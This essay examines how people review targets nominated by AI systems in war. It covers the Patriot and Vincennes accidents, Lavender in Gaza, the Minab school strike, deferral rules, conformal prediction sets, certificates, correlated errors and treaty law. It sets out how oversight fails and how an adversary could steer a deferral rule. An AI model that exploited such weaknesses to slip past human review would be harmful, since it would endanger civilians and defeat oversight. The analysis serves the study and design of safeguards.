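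The Army's remedy was to keep launchers on standby, which added a human step before firing. This failed on 2 April, when another battery's equipment showed an incoming ballistic missile and the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status. The system was set to engage automatically, so it fired. The supposed missile was an American F/A-18 fighter, and its pilot died.

Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and crews were used to leaving the automatic settings on. In the first accident, the crew had about a minute to question an on-screen symbol produced by the system that had made the mistake. In the second, the safeguard was an extra human step, which depended on everyone understanding that "ready" could mean "fire". The step took place exactly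 as the Army intended, yet nobody used it to decide whether to shoot.

People can also reject a correct judgment by the machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A reviewer under pressure may believe whatever seems to confirm the danger rather than defer to the machine.

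*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who have studied human control of air-defence systems, for the observation that some AI-enabled weapons already operate so quickly that their controllers feel outpaced and overwhelmed. The essay applies this to a pilot supervising drones. If the drones rapidly listed targets during a fight, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly included among them. An army reviewing targets on the ground can often slow down, unlike a crew facing an incoming missile.

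### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for the speed of human review comes from Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023, where many operators reportedly approved suggestions from the Lavender software in as little as 20 seconds. Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group, and it identified more than 37,000 targets in the campaign's early weeks. Responsible Statecraft traces the main account to Israeli military sources who spoke to +972 Magazine. *Black Box Warfare* repeats the figures, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

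On paper, the Israeli military's procedures require a series of steps to confirm that a target is military and to minimise collateral damage, and only a commander can make the final decision to use force, according to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*. The article also acknowledges that automation bias is a challenge. The NZ Herald reports that an intelligence analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

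Kahn and colleagues go further, arguing that the account of seconds-long reviews is probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Both could be true, since commanders might have set a low threshold for the score and operators might then have checked the resulting names quickly. Neither the written procedures nor testimony from a limited number of sources can show how long reviewers actually spent. The system's logs could, if they recorded when each reviewer opened a file and what the reviewer decided.

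If the 20-second figure is right, the number of targets alone does not explain why the reviews were so short. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could do in a month. An army at war might have had more urgent work for those analysts, but that would be a decision about priorities. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can notice that a file names the wrong person, if the error is obvious, but cannot investigate why the software gave someone a high score.

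### The school in Minab

More detail is available about one error in the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what is known comes from officials who described the findings to reporters.

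The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images had for years shown that the school had its own entrances, a playground and walls separating it from the compound. But the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, and the images they used were reportedly seven years old.

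The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence to help staff find and prioritise targets. Anthropic's Claude was part of it. Georgia Tech (2026) cites 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, while The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly the same number on the first day. We therefore can't tell from these reports how many suggestions people rejected.

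The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The database error was a human one, made years before the war. Cole and Wilkinson's report that an algorithm identified the target may still be correct, since software that drew on the database could have suggested the site.

There is better evidence that AI contributed in another way. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Pentagon investigators found that the command running the war relied heavily on Maven, and that staff apparently expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, staff relied on the system for a check that its maker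 had never promised. Treating the absence of a warning as reassurance is a form of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure this form, because participants only responded to advice they had received.

The military also had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first strikes of a new campaign. The building was a fixed target that the military had kept on record for years, so there was ample time to look at a recent photograph. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the strike, which Washington denies.

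### What reviewers need

Most proposals make time their first condition, but the Patriot crew had about a minute and still fired on the Tornado. Even years are of little use if nobody makes the right check, as happened at Minab. The experiments do not identify a minimum review time. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds gave participants less time and also hid more features, so either change could have caused the extra switching. A five-second minimum would prevent the fastest approvals, but it would not have given the Minab planners a newer satellite image.

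The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system under review. This condition has the most consistent support. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's assessment only against a fading memory, the Patriot operators had only the Patriot's own display, and the staff planning the strike on Minab worked from a record that an analyst had already contradicted elsewhere. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the participants' extra reluctance to trust the AI, which suggests that reviewers use such information when they have it. But it would help them catch errors only if some of it came from another source. If the software mislabelled the baker's vehicle as a military truck, three lines explaining that label could all repeat the same mistake.

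Reviewers can also miss mistakes because of what the system leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the machine's choice, with systems that narrow the options before the commander looks. Even a careful reviewer cannot compare the recommended target with one that never appears on the screen. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That would be an easy second source to add, although an enemy could edit a public map.

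The West Point results on training are encouraging but cannot separate the effect of training from selection and skill. Berger's reanalysis suggests that practice should include the correct answers, so that reviewers learn the machine's weaknesses and their own. War seldom provides these answers. A reviewer who approves an attack on a truck may never find out who was inside, particularly if the drone destroyed its own recording. Armies could instead train people on old cases in which investigators later established the truth, including embarrassing ones. Surveys cannot replace such tests. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at two American war colleges what shaped their trust in AI, but an officer's stated trust does not show whether he or she would notice the system's mistakes.

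There is much less evidence about authority to refuse. Participants in the aircraft experiments could reject any recommendation without angering a superior or delaying an operation, so the results don't show how people behave under those pressures. In the operational cases, people had formal authority. Israeli procedures reserve the final decision for a commander, and the American commander in the Iran war said that humans decided what to attack and when. Neither fact establishes whether a junior analyst could have stopped a strike on the first day. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and the way armies evaluate staff determine whether people treat judgement as a duty or as an obstacle to speed. This is commentary rather than measurement, but an army could test it by recording how often reviewers refuse and what happens to them afterwards.

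Volume affects all the other conditions, because a longer queue leaves less time for each case and makes refusals more disruptive. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. Someone then has to check more than 180 times as many targets. Armies may also reduce the number of people who can check them. Kahn and colleagues cite an American exercise using Maven in which 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. With a staff that small, far fewer people might recognise that a target is a school.

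No experiment here varied the length of the queue, but one tested tired people. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined how well people detected undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired reviewer might therefore be more confident when approving a mistaken nomination, and colleagues who relied on that confidence would have less reason to check it.

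An army could find its own limit by planting known errors among real nominations, blocking any attack on them, and measuring how many its reviewers rejected at different speeds and times of day. By the arithmetic used for weapons trials, if reviewers caught all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate for such errors would probably be below 5%. The test would have to include errors like the one at Minab, where the image and the label looked consistent and only a separate record showed that the building was a school.

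## How guarantees and human review work in combination

Reviewers with too many nominations need a way to choose which to check closely. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the retired US admiral Mark Montgomery says that the military is processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. A single review post staffed around the clock could spend about 86 seconds on each of 1,000 nominations. If the system could safely remove 800 from the queue, the other 200 would get just over seven minutes each.

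### Reviewing everything, or only the abstentions

The simplest rule is to send every nomination to a person. Nobody has to identify the doubtful ones beforehand, but it relies on reviewers examining the last case of the day as carefully as the first.

The system could instead send a person only its abstentions, the cases in which its certificate or confidence score falls below a threshold. The weapon would then act on the remaining nominations without human review. This is safe only if nearly all the errors are among the abstentions. A robustness certificate is weak evidence of that, since a wrong label can have one too. Confidence scores are meant to track correctness more directly, but they can also fail.

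In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 members of the public the same questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and groups of people deciding by majority answered 49.9% correctly. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have added about nine points. The best rule based on confidence added 0.4 points, too small a gain for the study to distinguish from chance. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on the deception questions its confidence separated the two no better than chance.

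Trained analysts looking at images might do better than the public did on these questions, but however good the analysts are, a threshold cannot catch a recogniser's confident mistakes.

Two systems of similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. With 1,000 nominations a day, 24 hours of review time would allow about 220 seconds for each of the first system's 392 reviews, or 292 seconds for each of the second's 296. An army that compared only accuracy before buying would miss this difference.

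### Learning when to defer

An abstention rule considers only the machine's doubts. In learning to defer, developers also take account of the person's likely mistakes. They train a rule that sends an image to a person if

P(machine wrong | image) > P(person wrong | image) + c,

where c is a charge for using the person's time. Suppose the recogniser has a 10% chance of mislabelling a truck in snow, analysts have a 4% chance, and the army sets c at 3 points. The truck then goes to an analyst, because 10 is more than 7. In summer, with error rates of 2% and 1%, the machine keeps the case.

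According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced this use of human decisions in 2018. Developers can train the predictor and the deferral rule together, or train only the rule for a finished predictor. The second option would suit an army that has already approved a recogniser and does not want to repeat its trials.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) defines two quantities that determine whether deferral helps. The "opportunity" is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the person would be right, and the "risk" is the share in which the AI is right and the person would be wrong. A good deferral rule sends people as many of the first kind of case, and as few of the second, as possible. Learning such a rule requires many past cases that record both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer, and armies seldom have this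 data.

Deferral methods also assume that people will keep making decisions the same way once the system is running. Reviewers who know they receive only doubtful cases may become more suspicious, or may assume a colleague is handling anything dangerous. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further risks, including overreliance on imperfect experts and confusion about who is accountable. An enemy who could influence the deferral rule could keep a bad nomination away from the reviewer, so the rule also needs protection from manipulation, which is the subject of *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025).

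### Sets of possible labels

The recogniser can also show the reviewer every label that it considers plausible. Conformal prediction builds such a set with a guarantee attached:

1. Engineers collect n labelled images that the recogniser has not trained on.
2. They score each image as 1 minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the correct label. A high score means that the recogniser thought the truth unlikely.
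3. They choose an acceptable miss rate, α (alpha), and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and α = 5%, it is the 950th score.
4. For a new image, the software scores every possible label in the same way and shows those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.92, which lets in any label with a probability of at least 8%. If the recogniser gives the baker's vehicle 70% for "military truck", 25% for "civilian van" and 5% for "bus", the reviewer sees only the first two labels.

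The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the new image and the 999 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate recogniser, although a poor one will produce large sets.

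Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people sometimes misread this guarantee. The 95% is an average over many images, not the chance that a particular set is right, and it may not hold if conditions change. The average can also hide serious errors concentrated in one group. If 100,000 vehicles use a road and 1,000 are military, a 5% miss rate allows 5,000 sets without the true label. The guarantee would still hold if all 5,000 belonged to civilian vehicles whose sets contained only "military truck". Some versions guarantee coverage within groups that engineers choose in advance, such as images taken at night, but they need more data.

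Hullman and colleagues also point out that a set doesn't show which of its labels is more likely, so the best way to use one is unclear. Earlier work found that sets suit a person who wants to limit the worst outcome. A targeting rule could therefore forbid an attack whenever the set contains a civilian label, which would have protected the baker.

There is reasonable evidence that conformal prediction sets help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 450 people each did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying emotions in comments or classifying names in sentences. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw conformal sets with the same coverage. On every task, people with conformal sets were more accurate than those with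 three labels. But on two of the tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with either kind of help.

Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that prediction sets were no better than simpler displays on easy images, and sometimes worse. The sets gave some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. That would be useful in snow, but the coverage guarantee may also fail in those conditions.

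Designers must also decide whether the reviewer may choose a label outside the set. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which experts did better when they had to choose from the set. A targeting system should adopt that restriction only if reviewers have an unlimited right to reject. Otherwise, if the set for the baker's van contained only "military truck", a reviewer who could see the mattresses would have no correct answer.

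### The joint error

For every one of these arrangements, the chance that a nomination leads to a wrong attack is

P(wrong attack) = P(nomination wrong) × P(reviewer accepts, given it is wrong).

For a nomination that goes ahead without review, the second factor is 1. The formula is always true, but people can easily use the wrong error rate for the reviewer. Suppose 10% of nominations are wrong and the reviewer mislabels 5% of ordinary images. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. But the images behind wrong nominations have already misled the recogniser and may be unusually hard. If the reviewer accepts half of the wrong nominations, the true figure is 5%.

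*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a hopeful example, in which a person who finds 80% of hazards works alongside an AI that finds 60%. If their misses are independent, 20% × 40% = 8% of hazards get past both. But if the AI finds only hazards that the person also finds, 20% get past both and the AI adds nothing. In general, the chance that both miss a hazard is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of their errors, which is positive when they tend to miss the same hazards.

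Researchers have already studied this problem in medicine. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled how a person and a computer aid together check X-ray films for cancer, focusing on whether the two fail on the same films. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), the same three researchers and a colleague reanalysed the decisions of 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without computer help. They warned that common ways of assessing such aids can miss cases in which the aid makes a decision worse.

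### When both checks use one image

When a reviewer and a recogniser work from the same image, smoke, glare or a bad camera angle can hide the mattresses from both, and a plywood dummy can fool both. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that a calculation based on independent errors can be very inaccurate when people and models share such weaknesses. Cresswell and colleagues found signs of this in their trial. Unaided people did worse on the examples for which the model produced large sets, so the same examples tended to be hard for both.

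*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports a simulation in which three AI reviewers judged unsafe tasks by majority vote. The group failed on 0.4% of the tasks under normal conditions and on 99.6% when the reviewers shared a faulty observation. People may be more suspicious of a strange image than simulated reviewers are, but a person who sees only that image has little other evidence to check it against.

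The checks are closest to independent when an enemy makes changes too faint to see. Such a change might make the recogniser label the baker's van a military truck, but the reviewer would still see a van. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a person may be the strongest defence against these attacks. Most robustness certificates cover the same attacks, so when the image is clear, the certificate duplicates the reviewer's protection, and neither detects the dummy. The certificate adds more when the image is blurred and the reviewer has to rely on the label.

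Showing the reviewer the machine's answer creates another kind of dependence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) assumes for its calculations that neither the human nor the machine sees the other's answer first, but acknowledges that this may not hold in many real deployments. It does not hold when a person reviews a machine's nominations, because the reviewer sees the machine's answer in the nomination itself.

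Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse what they call correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's advice as independent of their own information when both come from the same evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds between a military truck and a van, and the image makes the truck four times as likely. The reviewer should be 80% sure that it is a truck. If the recogniser reaches the same odds from the same image, and the reviewer counts this as fresh evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If the reviewer then treats a certificate as a third opinion of equal weight, the odds become 64 to 1, or more than 98%, even though neither the recogniser nor the certificate has added new evidence about the vehicle.

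In their model, the result depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, advice helps even people who make this mistake. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and only a stronger AI helps them. With heavy overlap, a person with AI advice is never the best option. The person alone does best until the AI improves enough to do better alone. This gives Cummings's case for certification some theoretical support, at least where the person and the AI work from the same camera.

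A follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), adds the person's level of trust. When the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person already knows, more trust makes the double-counting worse. The word "certified" on a screen could raise trust without adding any evidence about the target.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. It certifies 800, including 40 of the wrong ones, and leaves 200 uncertified, including the other 60. Certification is informative here because only 5% of certified nominations are wrong, compared with 30% of uncertified ones.

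| Arrangement | Wrong attacks, certified | Wrong attacks, uncertified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees all 1,000 without certificates and catches half of the errors | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Reviewer sees the certificates and catches 10% of certified errors and 80% of the others | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Certified nominations go ahead unreviewed; reviewer catches 80% of the other errors | 40 | 12 | 52 |
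| Certified nominations go ahead unreviewed; weapon holds fire on the rest | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Showing the reviewer the certificates prevents two wrong attacks. The reviewer catches many more errors in uncertified cases but nearly stops checking the certified ones, and the two effects almost cancel out. If the extra time raised detection on uncertified cases to only 75% instead of 80%, 51 wrong attacks would remain, and the army would do better not to show the certificates.

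Three-quarters of the remaining wrong attacks would now have both a certificate and a person's approval. That might make it harder for an investigator to find the error and for the commander to believe there was one.

The reviewer can spend the full 432 seconds on each uncertified case only by ignoring the certified cases. Spending ten seconds on each of the 800 certified cases would use 8,000 seconds and leave 392 seconds for each uncertified case. In the example, those brief checks reduce the number of wrong attacks from 52 to 48.

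Holding fire on every uncertified nomination produces the fewest wrong attacks and needs no reviewer, but it also gives up 140 correct nominations. Sending the 200 uncertified nominations to a reviewer recovers the correct ones that the reviewer approves, but also leads to 12 wrong attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the targets and the harm from each mistaken attack, neither of which the certificate measures.

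The reviewer's average accuracy could hide all of this. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that help from an AI can make people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong, leaving their overall accuracy unchanged. Xu and colleagues found a related pattern when they showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. An army should therefore count the errors its reviewers catch in certified nominations separately from those they catch in uncertified ones.

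### The false-reassurance objection

Some critics conclude that adding a reviewer to an opaque system reassures people more than it protects them. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that reviewers who cannot keep up with a fast system will improvise in ways that leave only an "illusion of human control". These reviewers may bundle many recommendations into one approval, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission. Certificates would make all three easier. A reviewer could approve all 800 certified nominations with one click, or lower the certification threshold until the queue became manageable, and the log would still record a person's approval for every attack.

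Their argument fits high-speed fighting best, and it is a prediction rather than a measurement. They think weapons that decide without people are probably inevitable and might even make more compassionate choices, and they don't conclude that armies should slow down. But others could accept their account of overloaded reviewers and ask for fewer nominations.

Uri Maoz calls the debate about humans in the loop a comforting distraction from an "intention gap" in AI systems, according to *measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to his essay. For the drone, the worry would be that a reviewer sees an image and a label but not why the model assigned that label. A certificate does not help, because it shows only that the label is stable. War on the Rocks makes the more limited point that illusory control can distract people from other solutions.

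In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) reports that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war because of a false intelligence report that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. People were involved throughout, but those who acted on the report may have had no way to tell how weak its basis was.

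In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did not report an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* notes that the computer had rated its data as highly reliable, and that Petrov relied on information outside that data. He caught something close to a certified error. One famous success doesn't establish how often others would do the same, and the article predicts that people will become more hesitant to overrule machines as the machines improve.

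### Making the checks independent

The best reply to these critics is that armies can change the design choices that cause much of the dependence. The most useful change would be to give the reviewer evidence that the recogniser did not use. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes such a system for protecting a military camp. A wide-area sensor detects movement and roughly classifies it, and separate cameras then give the officer a close view.

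The white paper also describes a periscope display that warns the user when the classifier is unsure. In one example, a coloured overlay shows that a harpoon has made a fishing boat look military to the classifier. These are designs, not test results. The camera is the stronger safeguard, because the overlay helps only if the harpoon is visible in the original image.

The independent evidence may be easy to find. The reply to Maoz points out that publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the school in Minab. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This change should catch some old records, but only if the software has a newer source to compare them with.

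A second AI system is a limited check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* suggests training an AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. For the drone, such an assistant might ignore the truck's shape and check whether the vehicle has made the same bread deliveries every morning.

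Designers can also have the person judge first. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI then refines it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a similar order, with safeguards against the AI spoiling a correct human judgement. A targeting reviewer could likewise write down what the vehicle appears to be before seeing the label or certificate. The reviewer would still know that the system had nominated the vehicle. Adding vehicles it had not nominated to the queue would prevent this, but reviewing them would take time.

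Hiding the certificates from reviewers while still using them to allocate time might work better. In the worked example, suppose reviewers spent 86 seconds on each certified nomination and 432 on each of the others, without knowing which were which. If they caught half of the errors among the certified nominations and 80% of the rest, 32 wrong attacks would remain instead of 48. This would take 1.8 review posts, so the army would have to staff a second one. Reviewers might still use the time allowed to guess which nominations were certified, and the army would need to test whether they did.

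None of this helps if reviewers are afraid to refuse. *Reentering the Loop* argues that armies must encourage people to intervene when circumstances call for it, and that nobody should be punished for an intervention that was justified at the time but turned out badly, though people should be held responsible for unjustified ones. A certificate could make that distinction harder to apply fairly, because a court or commander who doesn't know what "certified" covers may think that refusing to attack a certified target was unjustified.

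*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one of several safety layers and says its effectiveness depends on people, technology and organisation together. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* applies similar reasoning to weapons. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam in a desert, and a marine who keeps sand out of it will have less trouble than a novice. The article concludes that a weapon's reliability depends on the user, task and setting, so a general score for the weapon alone creates false confidence.

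By this reasoning, the 10% and 80% in the worked example describe one team using one display at one rate of work, rather than the reviewer, the recogniser or the certificate alone. They could change if the army moved the team to a snowy region or doubled the queue. Trials that approve the recogniser and the reviewers separately would not measure these percentages. However, the article considers an autonomous attack without a reviewer arguably acceptable when the target is an isolated enemy trench and the attack has tight limits on area and time.

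### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how robustness certificates affect which errors people catch when reviewing targets. Cullen and colleagues ask how to communicate certificates to other parts of an organisation, including its human operators, and call for research on how the wording affects users' expectations. They point to studies that have already examined similar questions about data privacy guarantees.

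The closest evidence comes from the aircraft-recognition task, in which cadets gave much more weight than the public did to a statement that the adviser had been extensively tested. That statement applied to the adviser as a whole, while a certificate applies to one image. Cadets might ignore a technical mark beside each label, or they might trust it even more than they trusted the statement about testing.

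A suitable experiment would randomly assign trained reviewers to see no certificate, the single word "certified", or a plain explanation such as "small changes to this image would not alter the label, but the label may be wrong". Some certified labels would have to be wrong. Researchers would count the errors reviewers caught among certified and uncertified nominations, and the correct nominations they rejected. They could repeat the test with a second sensor to see how much independent evidence helps.

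This study would require many reviews at realistic error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of certified errors caught, at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 390 such errors in each group. If 5% of certified nominations are wrong, each group would have to review about 7,800 of them. A higher error rate would reduce that number, but reviewers who see a mistake every few minutes are likely to stay more alert than those who see one in a morning.

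## What the law of war requires of the machine and of people

The most detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but lawyers generally treat its rules on distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty. Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025) that these rules require judgements that depend on context, and that combatants cannot delegate the duty to make them to a machine. A certificate can therefore be evidence that a commander acted lawfully, but it does not discharge any of the commander's duties.

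### The treaty rules one by one

| Rule | What a guarantee could show | What a reviewer could add | What neither settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review (Article 36) | How often the weapon errs in tested conditions, and that it cannot fire outside set limits | Trial results on how many of its errors people catch | Whether commanders will use it only in the conditions the lawyers assumed |
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | That small changes to the image did not produce the label | Signs of civilian use, such as mattresses on a roof | What is happening inside a vehicle or building |
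| Doubt about civilian status (Articles 50 and 52) | That the software holds fire below a set confidence score | Doubts that the score does not reflect | How much doubt is too much |
| Proportionality (Article 51) | Upper limits on area, time and number of attacks | An estimate of who is nearby and what the attack is worth | When expected harm becomes excessive |
| Precautions (Article 57) | That the weapon completes set checks before firing and stops on command | A second source, a delay or a different weapon | Whether some other precaution was feasible |

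Article 36 applies before any attack. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Certification by testing supplies much of the evidence by measuring how well the weapon performs. Lawyers then have to work out where, if anywhere, an army could lawfully use it given that performance. A recogniser that often confuses vans with military trucks might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful on the baker's road.

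The article sets no error rate and does not mention retraining. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks, would have called for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, which would usually include retraining the recogniser.

Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A recogniser helps most with nature, because objects such as tanks can generally be identified by their appearance. A bridge or a mobile-phone tower can stop being a military objective when circumstances change, as Trumbull points out, but it may still look exactly the same.

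Under Article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article defines doubt as a percentage, so whoever sets the software's threshold for holding fire is making a legal choice as well as a technical one.

Trumbull's example shows why one threshold will not suit every mission. He imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it flies over 50 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses, about one attack in 11 will hit a bus. If there are only five buses, about one in 100 will. The drone is the same in both cases, but a commander has much more reason for doubt in the first.

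He suggests using the drone at night, when buses are probably empty, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and fitting a smaller munition if civilians may be near real targets. These steps are sensible, and an engineer could prove that the software enforces the distance. But an empty bus is still a civilian object, and in a war people may flee in school buses at any hour. The commander also has to know about the problem with buses to take these precautions. An approval that mentioned only the 99% would hide that problem, so testers need to report errors separately for each kind of civilian object.

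Proportionality depends on the surroundings even when the weapon identifies its target correctly. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might strike a tank in an open field, where civilians are unlikely, or the same tank on a city street. Suppose the commander estimates a 20% chance of a strike in the city and expects ten civilian deaths there. The average is two deaths, which might seem acceptable for a tank. But if the law treats the city strike as a separate attack, the commander must weigh ten deaths. Tight limits on area and time reduce this problem because the commander has far fewer possible scenes to assess. For a mission of 20 minutes over one square kilometre, the area multiplied by the time is less than one 18,000th of the figure for Trumbull's example.

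Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide upon an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can cancel an attack only for reasons its software can recognise.

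The best legal argument for human review also rests on the word "feasible". If the communications link works and the target will still be there in a minute, it is easy to ask a person to check it, and an army that doesn't should be able to explain why. This argument depends on the reviewer catching errors. By the same reasoning, an army that could easily install a more accurate recogniser might have a duty to do so.

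According to Trumbull, combatants must make reasonable assessments in good faith from the information they have or should have. The law does not require certainty. He notes that long-range conventional weapons already involve some uncertainty, because circumstances can change between launch and impact.

### Must a person assess each target?

Whether the law ever requires a reviewer depends largely on when the duty to verify a target ends. If commanders can fulfil that duty before launch, they can send a weapon to look for trucks and leave it to work alone. Sari reads the ICRC as holding that the user must verify targets in full before activating the weapon. The ICRC also says people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. On that view, the user's assessment must stay valid for the whole mission, which helps to explain why the ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration.

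Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target at launch if the weapon is going to find the target later. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The duty in Article 57 concerns the actual person or object that an attacker selects.
2. When a commander sends a weapon to search for a category, that person or object is still unknown at activation.
3. The duty therefore continues until the weapon or a person has identified the particular target.

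He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and picking out the individual target. For the drone over the road, a commander can gather information about traffic beforehand and decide that trucks carrying ammunition are lawful targets. Trials give some evidence of the recogniser's reliability. But the drone picks out an individual truck only after launch, with equipment far more limited than a headquarters has. At that point it could mistake the baker's truck for a military one.

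The argument also affects proportionality. That rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so Sari reasons that verification has to come first. A commander who launches before finishing verification therefore cannot have finished weighing the civilian harm either.

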